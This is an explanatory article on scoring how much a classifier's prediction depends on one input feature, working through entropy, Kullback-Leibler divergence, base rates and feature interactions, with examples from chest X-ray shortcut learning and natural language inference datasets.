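# Measuring how much of a model's prediction depends on a single input feature

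## The question, the terms and a small worked classifier

A classifier is a model that takes an input, such as an X-ray image or a sentence, and outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. There are many ways to measure how much of that output comes from a single feature. A feature can be part of the input, such as a column in a table, a word, a patch of an image or the background of a photograph, or a property of the whole input, such as the language of a text. The measures often give different results for the same model, mostly because "comes from" has more than one meaning.

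In a typical example from medicine, a model estimates from a chest X-ray that the probability of pneumonia is 90 percent. A technician placed a small tag in the corner of the image, and the hospital that uses this kind of tag treats far more pneumonia patients than other hospitals. A doctor may reasonably ask how much of the 90 percent comes from the lungs and how much from the tag.

The example is close to a real one. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. One network was trained only to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for 99.95% of the images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Heat maps, which highlight the image regions that contribute most to an output, showed that this network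 had learned to detect a metal token in the corner. The heat maps were made for this network, so they don't show how much the pneumonia networks used the token, although Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, describe the result as a finding about the pneumonia detector.

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) reports that modern pretrained image encoders, the large general-purpose networks on which developers now build medical classifiers, raise overall performance but do not solve this problem. Much current work concerns the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung, because a classifier can learn to detect the drain and miss the disease. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a deliberately extreme training set of 1,152 X-rays, half with both a collapsed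 lung and a drain and half with neither. Accuracy on images like these cannot distinguish a model that detects collapsed lungs from one that detects drains.

### Confidence, entropy and divergence

When a disease is either present or absent, the model outputs two probabilities that add up to 1, for instance 0.9 for disease and 0.1 for no disease. "Confidence" can mean the probability of one class, such as the 0.9 for disease, or how concentrated the whole predicted distribution is, whichever class it favours. In the second sense, a prediction of 0.1 for disease is as confident as a prediction of 0.9, because the probability of no disease is then 0.9.

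A confident prediction can still be wrong. A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability p, a fraction p are positive. For example, nine in ten patients given a probability of 0.9 would have the disease. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on top of a medical image-and-text model. The classifiers ranked patients well on three tasks but were miscalibrated to some degree on all of them. Pedersen and colleagues measured confidence as the distance of the predicted probability from 0.5, the point of greatest uncertainty between two classes, so a prediction of 0.9 has a confidence of 0.4.

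Entropy extends the idea to any number of classes. Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948, in *Mathematical Theory of Communication*, as a measure of uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of class k and the sum runs over all classes. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three conditions: it changes continuously with the probabilities, it grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and it adds up consistently when one breaks a choice into successive smaller choices. Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain. It reaches its maximum, log K, when all K outcomes are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, so an even split between two classes has an entropy of 1 bit. For the 0.9/0.1 prediction the sum is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or 0.469 bits.

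The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares a distribution p with a reference distribution q:

D(p‖q) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The order matters, since the divergence of 0.9/0.1 from an even split is 0.531 bits, while that of an even split from 0.9/0.1 is 0.737 bits. If q gives every one of K classes the probability 1/K, the formula reduces to log K − H(p), the maximum possible entropy minus the entropy of the prediction. For the 0.9/0.1 prediction, that is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The divergence from uniform ranges from zero for a prediction spread evenly over the classes to log K for a completely certain one.

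"Divergence from uniform" describes a family of scores for how far a prediction lies from equal probabilities, rather than a single standard formula. The family includes the distance from 0.5 that Pedersen and colleagues used. For two classes, this distance and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from uniform always rank predictions the same way, but they space them differently. Raising the predicted probability from 0.7 to 0.9 doubles the distance from 0.5 and multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence by about four and a half.

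Equal probabilities are also not always the natural starting point. In the data of Zech and colleagues, 1.0% of the X-rays from Indiana University showed pneumonia. A model that ignored those images and always gave pneumonia a 1% probability would have a divergence from uniform of about 0.92 bits, close to the maximum, and none of that apparent confidence would come from the image. Any such score therefore needs a reference prediction, such as the uniform distribution, the class frequencies or the model's own average output.

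### Core and spurious features

The token is worrying because it has nothing to do with lungs. A feature is core if it is related to the label for the reason the task is meant to capture, and spurious if it correlates with the label in the data for some other reason. A spurious correlation can fail in other data.

Whether a feature is core or spurious depends on the intended task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates this with photographs of land birds and water birds. Water birds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label quite well. It is still spurious if the task is to recognise birds by their characteristics, since a land bird photographed at a lake is still a land bird. If the task were to sort the birds by habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird's own features would be spurious.

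Such a link can exist in the world, like the one between water birds and water. It can also come from how people collected the data, as when only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature. The metal token is more like the signature. It became informative about pneumonia when researchers pooled images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of X-rays were positive, with images from NIH, where 1.2% were.

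*Salient ImageNet* (2021), a study of spurious features in image classifiers, uses a simpler test. Core features are part of the object, as limbs are part of a dog, and spurious features only tend to appear alongside it. This test is easy to apply to photographs of objects but harder to apply to a diagnosis, which is not an object with parts. *Salient ImageNet* describes even its more formal version of the definition as incomplete, because other confounding factors may be present.

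### A classifier with two inputs

Researchers often add an artificial feature to their data so they know exactly what a model could be using. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added small squares to medical images to imitate hospital tags and treatment devices. The squares were associated with one of the two classes in the training images but were equally common in both classes in the test images, so a model that depended on them would do badly on the test.

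We can work through an even smaller case by hand. Suppose a classifier receives two yes/no features from the image of a lesion: whether the lesion has an irregular shape, and whether the image carries a hospital tag. The shape is a core feature, because irregular lesions are more often diseased, and the tag is a spurious one. The classifier's output is as follows.

| Irregular shape | Hospital tag | Predicted probability of disease |
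|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.6 |
| no | yes | 0.4 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

Each feature is present in half of the images, independently of the other, so each row covers a quarter of the images. The average output is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.5. This invented classifier is much easier to analyze than a real one, which may use thousands of features that tend to occur together.

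Suppose a patient's image has both features and the classifier predicts a probability of 0.9. We could measure how much of this prediction depends on the tag in several ways. One reasonable approach is to give the classifier only the tag and see what it predicts, though someone still has to choose a value for the shape, because the classifier requires one. Another is to keep the shape, remove the tag and see how much the predicted probability falls, which means comparing the first row of the table with the second. A third is to divide the prediction between the shape and the tag, so that their contributions add up to a total, and report the tag's share. A fourth is to edit the images, painting the tag out of some and into others, and record how the output changes.

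In this table, removing the tag and painting it out look like the same operation, because the table has rows for "no tag". The two operations differ for a feature such as the patient's age, which has no equivalent of "no tag". Changing the age from 70 to 40 shows what the model would output for a different patient, while withholding the age shows what it would output without that information.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a prediction among its features, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method relies on assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. Some of that disagreement may be error, but much of it can arise because the methods measure different things.

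### One prediction, the whole model and the training data

Different people need different answers. A patient or their doctor needs an answer about a single prediction. Zech and colleagues describe how a detector for collapsed lungs that had learned to look for drains could fail in an emergency department. The model may give a new patient a false all-clear because they have no drain yet. For this patient, the missing drain is the feature that matters. In the invented classifier, the absence of a tag is also as much a part of the input as its presence.

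Auditors and regulators have to judge a model across everyone it will affect. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, the World Health Organization's guidance and the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of medical devices all stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Testing a model at a new hospital helps an auditor, but it can miss the model's reliance on irrelevant cues. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that their models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other sources. Some of the remaining performance may also have come from irrelevant cues, such as how the patient was positioned, that differed between sick and healthy patients in both sets of images.

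Developers want to know what to repair, but they may not know which feature to test. Zech and colleagues trained a network that distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency-department ones without error. They learned why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital stored one department's images with inverted colours.

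A measure is local if it concerns one prediction and global if it summarises a model's behaviour over many inputs. A common way to get a global score is to average local ones, but positive and negative effects can cancel. If having a tag raises the output for some patients and lacking it lowers the output for the rest, the average can be zero even though the tag affects every patient's prediction. Comparing groups of patients can also mislead, because people with and without a drain differ in other ways too. The group labels can also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues looked closely at five images and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain".

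It is also easy to confuse a model with the data it learned from. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* uses "spurious correlation" only for a link in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that link. Zech and colleagues ranked patients in the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images purely by their hospital's pneumonia rate and reached an AUC of 0.861. (The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one; guessing gives 0.5.) That figure describes the data, since the ranking doesn't depend on any network trained on the images.

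To test whether networks exploit the difference, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with 5% pneumonia overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the same two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they are based on 39 pneumonia cases. But the rise at the original hospitals is large, and it followed a change in the link between hospital and disease, which is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia.

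A doctor cannot use it to work out how much of one patient's score came from the token. The network that identifies the hospital divided each picture into 49 regions. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of about 36 of those regions were each enough on their own to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the token would leave most of those regions unchanged.

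## Scoring a feature by what the model predicts from it alone

A stand-alone score measures what a model predicts when it receives only one feature. It can detect features that duplicate each other, such as the many image regions from which Zech and colleagues' network could identify the hospital. Removing these regions one at a time could make them all appear unimportant, because the remaining regions carry the same information.

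The main argument for this kind of score is that a feature that makes the model confident by itself can drive the prediction whatever else is present. Simple arithmetic supports this when the average prediction is close to 1. Suppose we paste a tag into the X-rays of many randomly chosen patients, and the model's probability of pneumonia averages 0.99. The average gap between the prediction and certainty is 0.01, so the gap is 0.1 or more in at most a tenth of the images. In at least nine-tenths, the model predicts pneumonia with a probability above 0.9, although the patients' lungs differ and many are healthy. If the average were exactly 1, the prediction would be 1 for every image.

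Models can make confident predictions from very little of their input. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks still made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, when people could not make out anything meaningful in the remaining pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, pixels from the image borders were enough to train and test a classifier.

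Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly deleted the least important word from a question or sentence for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. Often only one or two words remained. One model received a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and a question about what he had spent an investor's money on. When the question was reduced to the word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

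Both groups searched for fragments that preserved the prediction, so their results don't show how often a feature chosen in advance would be enough to preserve it. Feng and colleagues also shortened only the question, so the model still received the full paragraph about Tesla along with "did".

### Computing the score

Most models require a value for every input, so researchers have to simulate giving them a single feature. They can blank out everything else, for example by setting numbers to zero or pixels to grey. They can also fill in the other features many times with values from the data and average the predictions, although researchers disagree about how to choose those values. Or they can train a separate model that receives only the one feature. This shows how well the feature predicts the label, but not whether the original model uses it.

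*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that work by withholding features. Scoring features one at a time is among the least computationally demanding approaches because it requires only one test per feature. For a model with 20 features, that means 20 tests, while testing every combination of features would take more than a million.

Suppose the prediction from the one feature is p, which gives class k the probability pₖ. The uniform distribution U gives each of the K classes the probability 1/K. The score is the divergence of p from U:

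D(p‖U) = Σ pₖ log(pₖ / (1/K))

= Σ pₖ log pₖ + log K × Σ pₖ

= log K − H(p)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to 1 and Σ pₖ log pₖ is the entropy with its sign reversed.

The invented classifier predicts disease from a lesion's shape and a hospital tag. To find what it predicts from the tag alone, we average its output over the two possible shapes. With the tag present, it outputs 0.9 for an irregular shape and 0.4 for a regular one, so the prediction from the tag alone is 0.65. For an irregular shape alone, we average the output with the tag, 0.9, and the output without it, 0.6, which gives 0.75.

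| Features presented | Predicted probability of disease | Entropy (bits) | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag only | 0.65 | 0.934 | 0.066 |
| Irregular shape only | 0.75 | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0.531 |

The two single scores add up to 0.255 bits, less than half of the 0.531 bits for both features. The gap arises because, near an even split, the divergence grows with the square of the distance from 0.5, so two small steps in the same direction score more together than separately. The features do not interact, since the tag raises the probability by 0.15 from the average output of 0.5, the shape raises it by 0.25, and both together raise it by exactly 0.4.

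When features overlap, their individual scores can instead add up to more than their combined score. If two tags always appeared together, and the classifier output 0.9 for either one alone or for both, each tag would score 0.531 bits and so would the pair.

The score also depends on whether we average before or after scoring. In the table, we averaged the predictions before scoring them. If we scored the predictions of 0.9 and 0.4 separately and then averaged the scores, the tag would get 0.280 bits instead of 0.066. The extra 0.214 bits come from the difference between the two shapes, so they should not count towards the tag. In *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023) prove more generally that the two orders of calculation differ by a Kullback-Leibler divergence.

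Watson and colleagues also give a reason to measure uncertainty. In their example, one feature determines the average outcome and another determines how widely the outcome varies around that average. A method that explains only the expected outcome assigns no importance to the second feature, even though a user would need it to know how far to trust the prediction. A measure based on entropy can detect the second feature's effect.

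Scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. A probability of 0.9 for one class scores 0.531 bits when there are two classes. With ten classes, and the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the other nine, it scores 2.536 bits. Dividing each score by log K, where K is the number of classes, puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.53 and 0.76.

### How the base rate enters the score

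Covert and colleagues write the general form of a stand-alone score as u({i}) − u({}), the value of having only feature i minus the value of having no features. Watson and colleagues propose valuing a set of features by the negative entropy of the model's prediction from that set. The score is then the entropy with no features minus the entropy with only feature i. This equals log K − H(p) only if the model would give every class the same probability when it has no features, which a model trained on unbalanced data usually would not do.

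We can work out exactly how much this assumption adds to the score. Suppose a feature has several possible values. Value j occurs in a fraction wⱼ of the inputs and leads to the prediction pⱼ. Let m be the average of these predictions, m = Σ wⱼ pⱼ. Then:

Σ wⱼ D(pⱼ‖U) = Σ wⱼ D(pⱼ‖m) + D(m‖U)

In words, the mean divergence from uniform equals the mean divergence from the average prediction plus the average prediction's own divergence from uniform.

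For the proof, let pⱼₖ be the probability that prediction pⱼ gives to class k, and split the logarithm into two parts:

log(pⱼₖ / (1/K)) = log(pⱼₖ / mₖ) + log(mₖ / (1/K))

We multiply both sides by wⱼ pⱼₖ and sum over all values j and classes k. The left side becomes the mean divergence from uniform, and the first term on the right becomes the mean divergence from m. In the last term, the logarithm does not depend on j, so summing wⱼ pⱼₖ over j first gives mₖ, and the term becomes Σ mₖ log(mₖ / (1/K)) = D(m‖U).

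The proof works for any weighted collection of predictions, including predictions from different features, such as the individual words of a text. It also explains why the 0.280 bits above are the sum of 0.214 and 0.066. The reference doesn't have to be uniform either. *Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) states the result for any reference distribution as the "compensation identity", and *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) notes that it holds on any measurable space, so it covers continuous outcomes as well as classes.

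The identity explains a common error, in which an irrelevant feature gets a high score. Suppose 90% of patients have a disease, and the feature is the last digit of the patient's record number, which is unrelated to the disease. A sensible model that receives only this digit will output the base rate of 0.9 every time. All the predictions equal their average, so their mean divergence from it is zero, but the average diverges from uniform by 0.531 bits. The digit therefore scores 0.531 bits, as much as the tag and the shape together scored in the balanced example.

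The base rate also raises the scores of weakly informative features. If a feature leads to a prediction of 0.95 for half of these patients and 0.85 for the other half, its mean score is 0.552 bits. Only 0.021 bits of that come from differences between the feature's values, and the rest comes from the base rate.

### Choosing another reference prediction

The remedy is to measure the divergence from what the model would predict without the feature, taking either the class frequencies or the model's average output as that prediction. The record number then correctly scores zero.

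When the reference is uniform, the divergence from the reference equals the reduction in entropy. With any other reference the two differ, so researchers have to choose between them. Suppose again that 90% of patients have the disease. Given a test result, the model predicts a probability of disease of 0.5 for a fifth of the patients and 1 for the rest, which averages 0.9.

| Predicted probability of disease | Share of patients | Divergence from uniform (bits) | Divergence from class frequencies (bits) | Reduction in entropy (bits) |
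|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0 | 0.737 | −0.531 |
| 1.0 | 80% | 1 | 0.152 | 0.469 |
| Mean | | 0.800 | 0.269 | 0.269 |

The result that lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.5 matters to a patient, but the new prediction's divergence from uniform is zero, while its divergence from the class frequencies is large. The reduction in entropy is negative because the model is less certain after the result than before it.

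Bezzi (2006), in *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus*, compared four measures of this kind, used in neuroscience to measure how much a nerve cell's response conveys about a single stimulus. Averaged over all stimuli, both the divergence from the average response and the reduction in entropy equal the mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another, as with the two means of 0.269 bits in the table. None of the four measures has every desirable property. For single stimuli, the divergence is never negative but does not add up over successive features of a stimulus, while the reduction in entropy adds up but can be negative.

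In the invented classifier, the prediction starts from an even split. The shape reduces its entropy by 0.189 bits and the tag then reduces it by another 0.342, which add up to the total reduction of 0.531. The divergences of each new prediction from the previous one, 0.189 bits for the shape and 0.105 for the tag, add up to only about 0.29.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. One of Bezzi's examples is a place cell, a nerve cell that fires mainly when a rat is in one location. That location was the most informative by divergence, but it could be the least informative by reduction in entropy, because the cell's firing rate varied there and was constant everywhere else. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) calls negative values misinformative because they increase uncertainty. That term would be misleading for the test result in the table, which may be accurate.

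Using class frequencies as the baseline also ties the score to a particular dataset. For the same model and image, a prediction of 0.342 scores zero against the 34.2% pneumonia rate in the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.27 bits against the 1.2% rate in the NIH X-rays. The baseline also makes the scale uneven. With class frequencies of 90% and 10%, a model scores 0.152 bits when it is certain of the common class and 3.32 bits when it is certain of the rare one.

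Another option is to keep the base rate and the evidence apart. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, do this with the weight of evidence, which they define through the odds of a class, its probability divided by the probability of the alternative:

log odds with the feature = log odds without it + weight of evidence

If learning that a patient has a fever doubles the odds of flu, the fever has a weight of log 2, or 1 bit, however common flu is. The useless record number has a weight of zero. Separating the weight from the prior probability is meant to counter the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to neglect how common a class is. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues had ten machine-learning practitioners use a tool based on this idea. Most could answer questions with it, but some struggled to understand prior class probabilities. The study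 was small, but it suggests that even specialists may misread a score whose reference isn't uniform.

*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious features in text classifiers, uses texts without the feature as the reference. For a feature that usually occurs with a certain label, the method selects training texts that contain the feature but have a different label, and counts how often the model predicts the usual label anyway. If this rate is significantly higher than the rate for texts without the feature, the method then tests the feature with edited texts. The comparison depends on finding enough texts that have the feature but not its usual label, and the stronger the correlation between the two, the fewer of these texts there are.

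For some tasks, the uniform distribution is the right reference. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue in *Competency Problems* (2021) that in language understanding no single word should reveal the label, because the meaning of a text depends on how its words combine. The word "amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but it can also follow a negation. In the problems they define, the labels are evenly distributed given any single feature, so any divergence from uniform is a flaw in the data. They also test models on single words. They accept that a practical review classifier may benefit from using "amazing", since their standard is for testing whether a model understands language.

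### Features that matter only in combination

The main weakness of stand-alone scores is that they can miss features whose effects depend on each other. For example, a second classifier with the same two inputs might output 0.9 when exactly one is present and 0.1 when both or neither are. Each feature is again present in half the images, independently of the other.

When the tag is present, the model outputs 0.1 for an irregular shape and 0.9 for a regular one, so its prediction from the tag alone is 0.5. The prediction is also 0.5 when the model knows only that the tag is absent, or only the shape, so every stand-alone score is zero. Yet each full prediction diverges from uniform by 0.531 bits, and changing either feature always moves the output from 0.9 to 0.1 or back. Using the model's average output as the reference leaves the scores at zero, because that average is also 0.5.

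Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, discuss the deterministic version of this rule, exclusive or, in which neither input provides any information alone but the two together determine the outcome. They divide the information that two sources provide into the part unique to each source, the redundant part that both provide, and the synergistic part that only the combination provides. One source alone provides its unique part and the redundant part, so adding up single-feature scores counts the redundant information twice and leaves out the synergistic information.

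A score of exactly zero is a special case that depends on how common the features are. If 80% of images had the tag, the prediction from an irregular shape alone would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The shape's score would rise from zero to 0.173 bits, while the tag's score would stay at zero. The classifier itself would not change, and every prediction would still depend on both features.

Blanking out the other feature causes the opposite error. If a blank counts as "absent", the model predicts 0.9 from the tag alone, and the tag scores 0.531 bits. Adding an irregular shape lowers the output to 0.1, so this score doesn't show that the tag produces a confident prediction whatever else is present. The argument for stand-alone scores therefore requires a prediction that stays high on average over many realistic versions of the rest of the input, not just on one blank.

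This limitation is especially serious for the language tasks that Gardner and colleagues describe. If no single word carries information about the label, a model that understood the texts perfectly could have a stand-alone score of zero for every word, as would a model that ignored its input and always predicted equal probabilities.

### Direction and calibration

The score is also the same whichever class the prediction favours. In the first invented classifier, the tag alone gives 0.65 when it is present and 0.35 when it is absent, and both score 0.066 bits. A feature can therefore seem to support a prediction that it opposes. Suppose a feature alone leads the model to give "no disease" a probability of 0.9, but the full input leads it to give "disease" a probability of 0.9. The feature scores 0.531 bits even though the other features outweighed it. Reporting the favoured class next to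 the score avoids this mistake. The weight of evidence has a sign, so it would be 0.893 bits towards disease when the tag is present and 0.893 bits away from it when absent.

Miscalibration also affects the score. If a model outputs 0.9 for a group of patients of whom 70% are ill, the score is 0.531 bits, while a calibrated prediction of 0.7 would score 0.119. This is not necessarily an error when the goal is to describe the model, because the overconfidence is a real property of the model. It becomes a problem if the model is overconfident only on the artificial input that contains a single feature.

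Feng and colleagues attribute their results partly to overconfidence of this kind. Standard training does not teach a model to be uncertain about fragments, so they fine-tuned their models to produce high-entropy predictions on shortened inputs. Accuracy on ordinary inputs changed by less than one percentage point, but the average length of the shortest questions that preserved the reading-comprehension model's answers rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words. A model can therefore become much less confident on fragments with little change in its accuracy on complete inputs. The fine-tuning may also have changed which words the models use in complete inputs, and accuracy alone doesn't show whether it did.

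A well-calibrated model can still rely on spurious features. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2024) tested five language models on eight classification tasks. They measured expected calibration error by grouping predictions with similar confidence and averaging the gap between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size. They counted a prediction as a shortcut when the words that contributed most to it were among the 5% of words most strongly associated with the predicted label.

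On a news-topic task, all five models had a calibration error of 0.01, while between 92% and 97% of their predictions counted as shortcuts. Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but on a question-classification task, BERT had both the highest share of shortcuts, at 97.4%, and by far the worst calibration error, at 0.39. Their criterion also counts some relevant words as shortcuts, such as "President" in world news. The news-topic result is still a warning that low calibration error doesn't rule out reliance on spurious features, because a word that reliably goes with the label in the test data can make a model both confident and correct, whether the word is a core feature or a spurious one.

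## Single words and a text classifier's confidence

Much of the evidence about stand-alone prediction comes from text classifiers, where the feature is a single word. The usual task is natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) gives an example with the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness." The hypothesis "There are two women outdoors" is an entailment, and "There are two women in the living room" is a contradiction.

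Both hypotheses come from SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Crowd workers received a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote a hypothesis for each label. The label describes how the two sentences relate, so no word in the hypothesis should reveal it. But workers who needed to contradict a caption about an activity often wrote that the person was sleeping, so the word "sleeping" came to predict the contradiction label.

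### How a word comes to reveal a label

Gardner and colleagues' assumption, that no single word should move the label probabilities away from uniform, describes an ideal dataset. Gardner and colleagues also model how real datasets come to violate it. Suppose there are two labels, and both are equally likely among texts that contain a certain word. Someone collects examples at random, but whenever the word appears with label 0, they discard the example with probability r and draw another. Of every 200 examples with the word, all 100 with label 1 stay, and so do 100(1 − r) with label 0. The share with label 1 is then:

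p = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias, r is 0 and p is 0.5. If the person discards a fifth of the unwelcome examples, p is 0.556, and if they discard all of them, p is 1. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model approximates the outcome of many known biases, not that people work this way. Collecting more data the same way leaves p at 0.556 but makes the bias easier to detect.

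Their test for detecting it is a z-statistic, which measures how many standard errors an observed share lies from the expected one:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of examples with the word, p̂ is the share of them that have the label, and p₀ is the share we would expect without bias. When p̂ is 0.556 and p₀ is 0.5, a word that appears in 100 examples has a z of 1.1, which could easily be due to chance. With the same shares, a word that appears in 10,000 examples has a z of 11, which is very unlikely to be due to chance.

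Gardner and colleagues calculated z for about 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ set to one third because there are three labels. With so many words, some would score high by chance, so they divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raised the threshold for z to about 5. A very large number of words exceeded it, many more than earlier searches would have found, because those searches ranked words only by p̂.

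We can calculate z for individual words from the counts that Proebsting and Poliak published for part of SNLI. The last column below gives the divergence of the label frequencies from uniform, assuming the other two labels share the remainder equally. The last row is a hypothetical common word.

| Word | Label | p̂ | n | z | Divergence from uniform (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sleeping | contradiction | 0.84 | 1,747 | 44.9 | 0.79 |
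| Nobody | contradiction | 0.93 | 592 | 30.8 | 1.15 |
| vacation | neutral | 0.94 | 141 | 15.3 | 1.20 |
| (common word) | any | 0.36 | 10,000 | 5.7 | 0.002 |

For the three real words, z and the divergence give opposite rankings. The divergence measures how strongly a word indicates a label, while z measures how sure we can be that the link isn't chance. Because z grows with a word's frequency, the two words with the highest z for the neutral label in all of SNLI are "for" and "to". A high z alone is therefore no reason to expect a confident prediction.

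*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) weighs frequency differently, using its logarithm so that common but uninformative phrases matter less. Each of the 15 word pairs it ranks highest for contradiction has that label more than 85% of the time.

The expected share p₀ also doesn't have to be the same for every label. *CKBP v2* (Fang, Do and colleagues, 2023) applied the z-test to 3,852 words in a dataset of statements that experts had labelled plausible or implausible. Only about a fifth were plausible, so the paper set p₀ to each label's share of the dataset. With p₀ at 0.5, most of the common words would have looked like signs of implausibility.

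### The same words in a trained model

To find out whether trained models use these correlations, Gardner and colleagues tested two pretrained language models, ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, a much smaller inference dataset. They entered a single word as the premise with an empty hypothesis, then did the reverse, and averaged the two probabilities for the label they were studying. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label for which it had the highest z. For each label, they then compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest.

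On SNLI, the average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues think the datasets likely differ because of their size, since RTE has about a hundredth as much data as SNLI.

The low-z words are the reference in this test. If the model favours one label whenever its input is nearly empty, that preference affects both groups of words and largely cancels when they are compared. The differences are good evidence that the model's output for a lone word follows the word's statistics in the training data, but they are modest. If the probability of entailment were one third for the low-z words, it would be 48% for the high-z words, a divergence from uniform of about 0.07 bits out of a possible 1.58.

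*UNMASK* shows that a model may not depend on a pattern even when the pattern is associated with a label in the data. It searched MNLI, another inference dataset, and found ten surface patterns associated with a label. It then edited texts to remove each pattern and measured whether the label's probability fell. BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, depended on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. One pattern multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but neither model depended on it.

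The same method found no dependence on any of the 13 sentiment words and phrases it could test in film reviews, even though such features raised the odds of their label about fivefold on average. The model may still have depended on sentiment words, because the edits are meant to preserve the text's meaning and may have replaced one favourable expression with another.

### Models that read only the hypothesis

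A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested on hypotheses without their premises. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes a typical one, in which a pretrained language model encodes the hypothesis and a final layer turns the encoding into probabilities for the three labels. The baseline's accuracy describes the data, not a model that reads both sentences. The same is true of the ranking of patients by hospital in Zech and colleagues' X-ray data.

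Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, trained RoBERTa on SNLI twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on premises and hypotheses together. The hypothesis-only model was right 70% of the time, about twice as often as guessing, and the full model was right 91% of the time. They then chose pairs that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-frequency model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field. The rewritten premise had her riding through the Sahara, so the hypothesis followed from it.

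A model that ignored the premise would repeat the old label and be wrong. The full model was right for 76% to 90% of the rewritten pairs in five of the six kinds of label change. It was right for only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment, so it may still have relied on the hypothesis in many of those cases. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful baseline is a warning that a full model might ignore the premise, but doesn't prove that it does.

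Later work supports a more mixed conclusion. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and datasets, and finds that full models may still rely on one part of the input, depending on the task and the data. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) tests the full model more directly by pairing each hypothesis with an uninformative premise. This is a stand-alone test with a whole sentence, the hypothesis, as the feature. RoBERTa's accuracy was 23.3 points higher for hypotheses that contain known clues than for those that don't.

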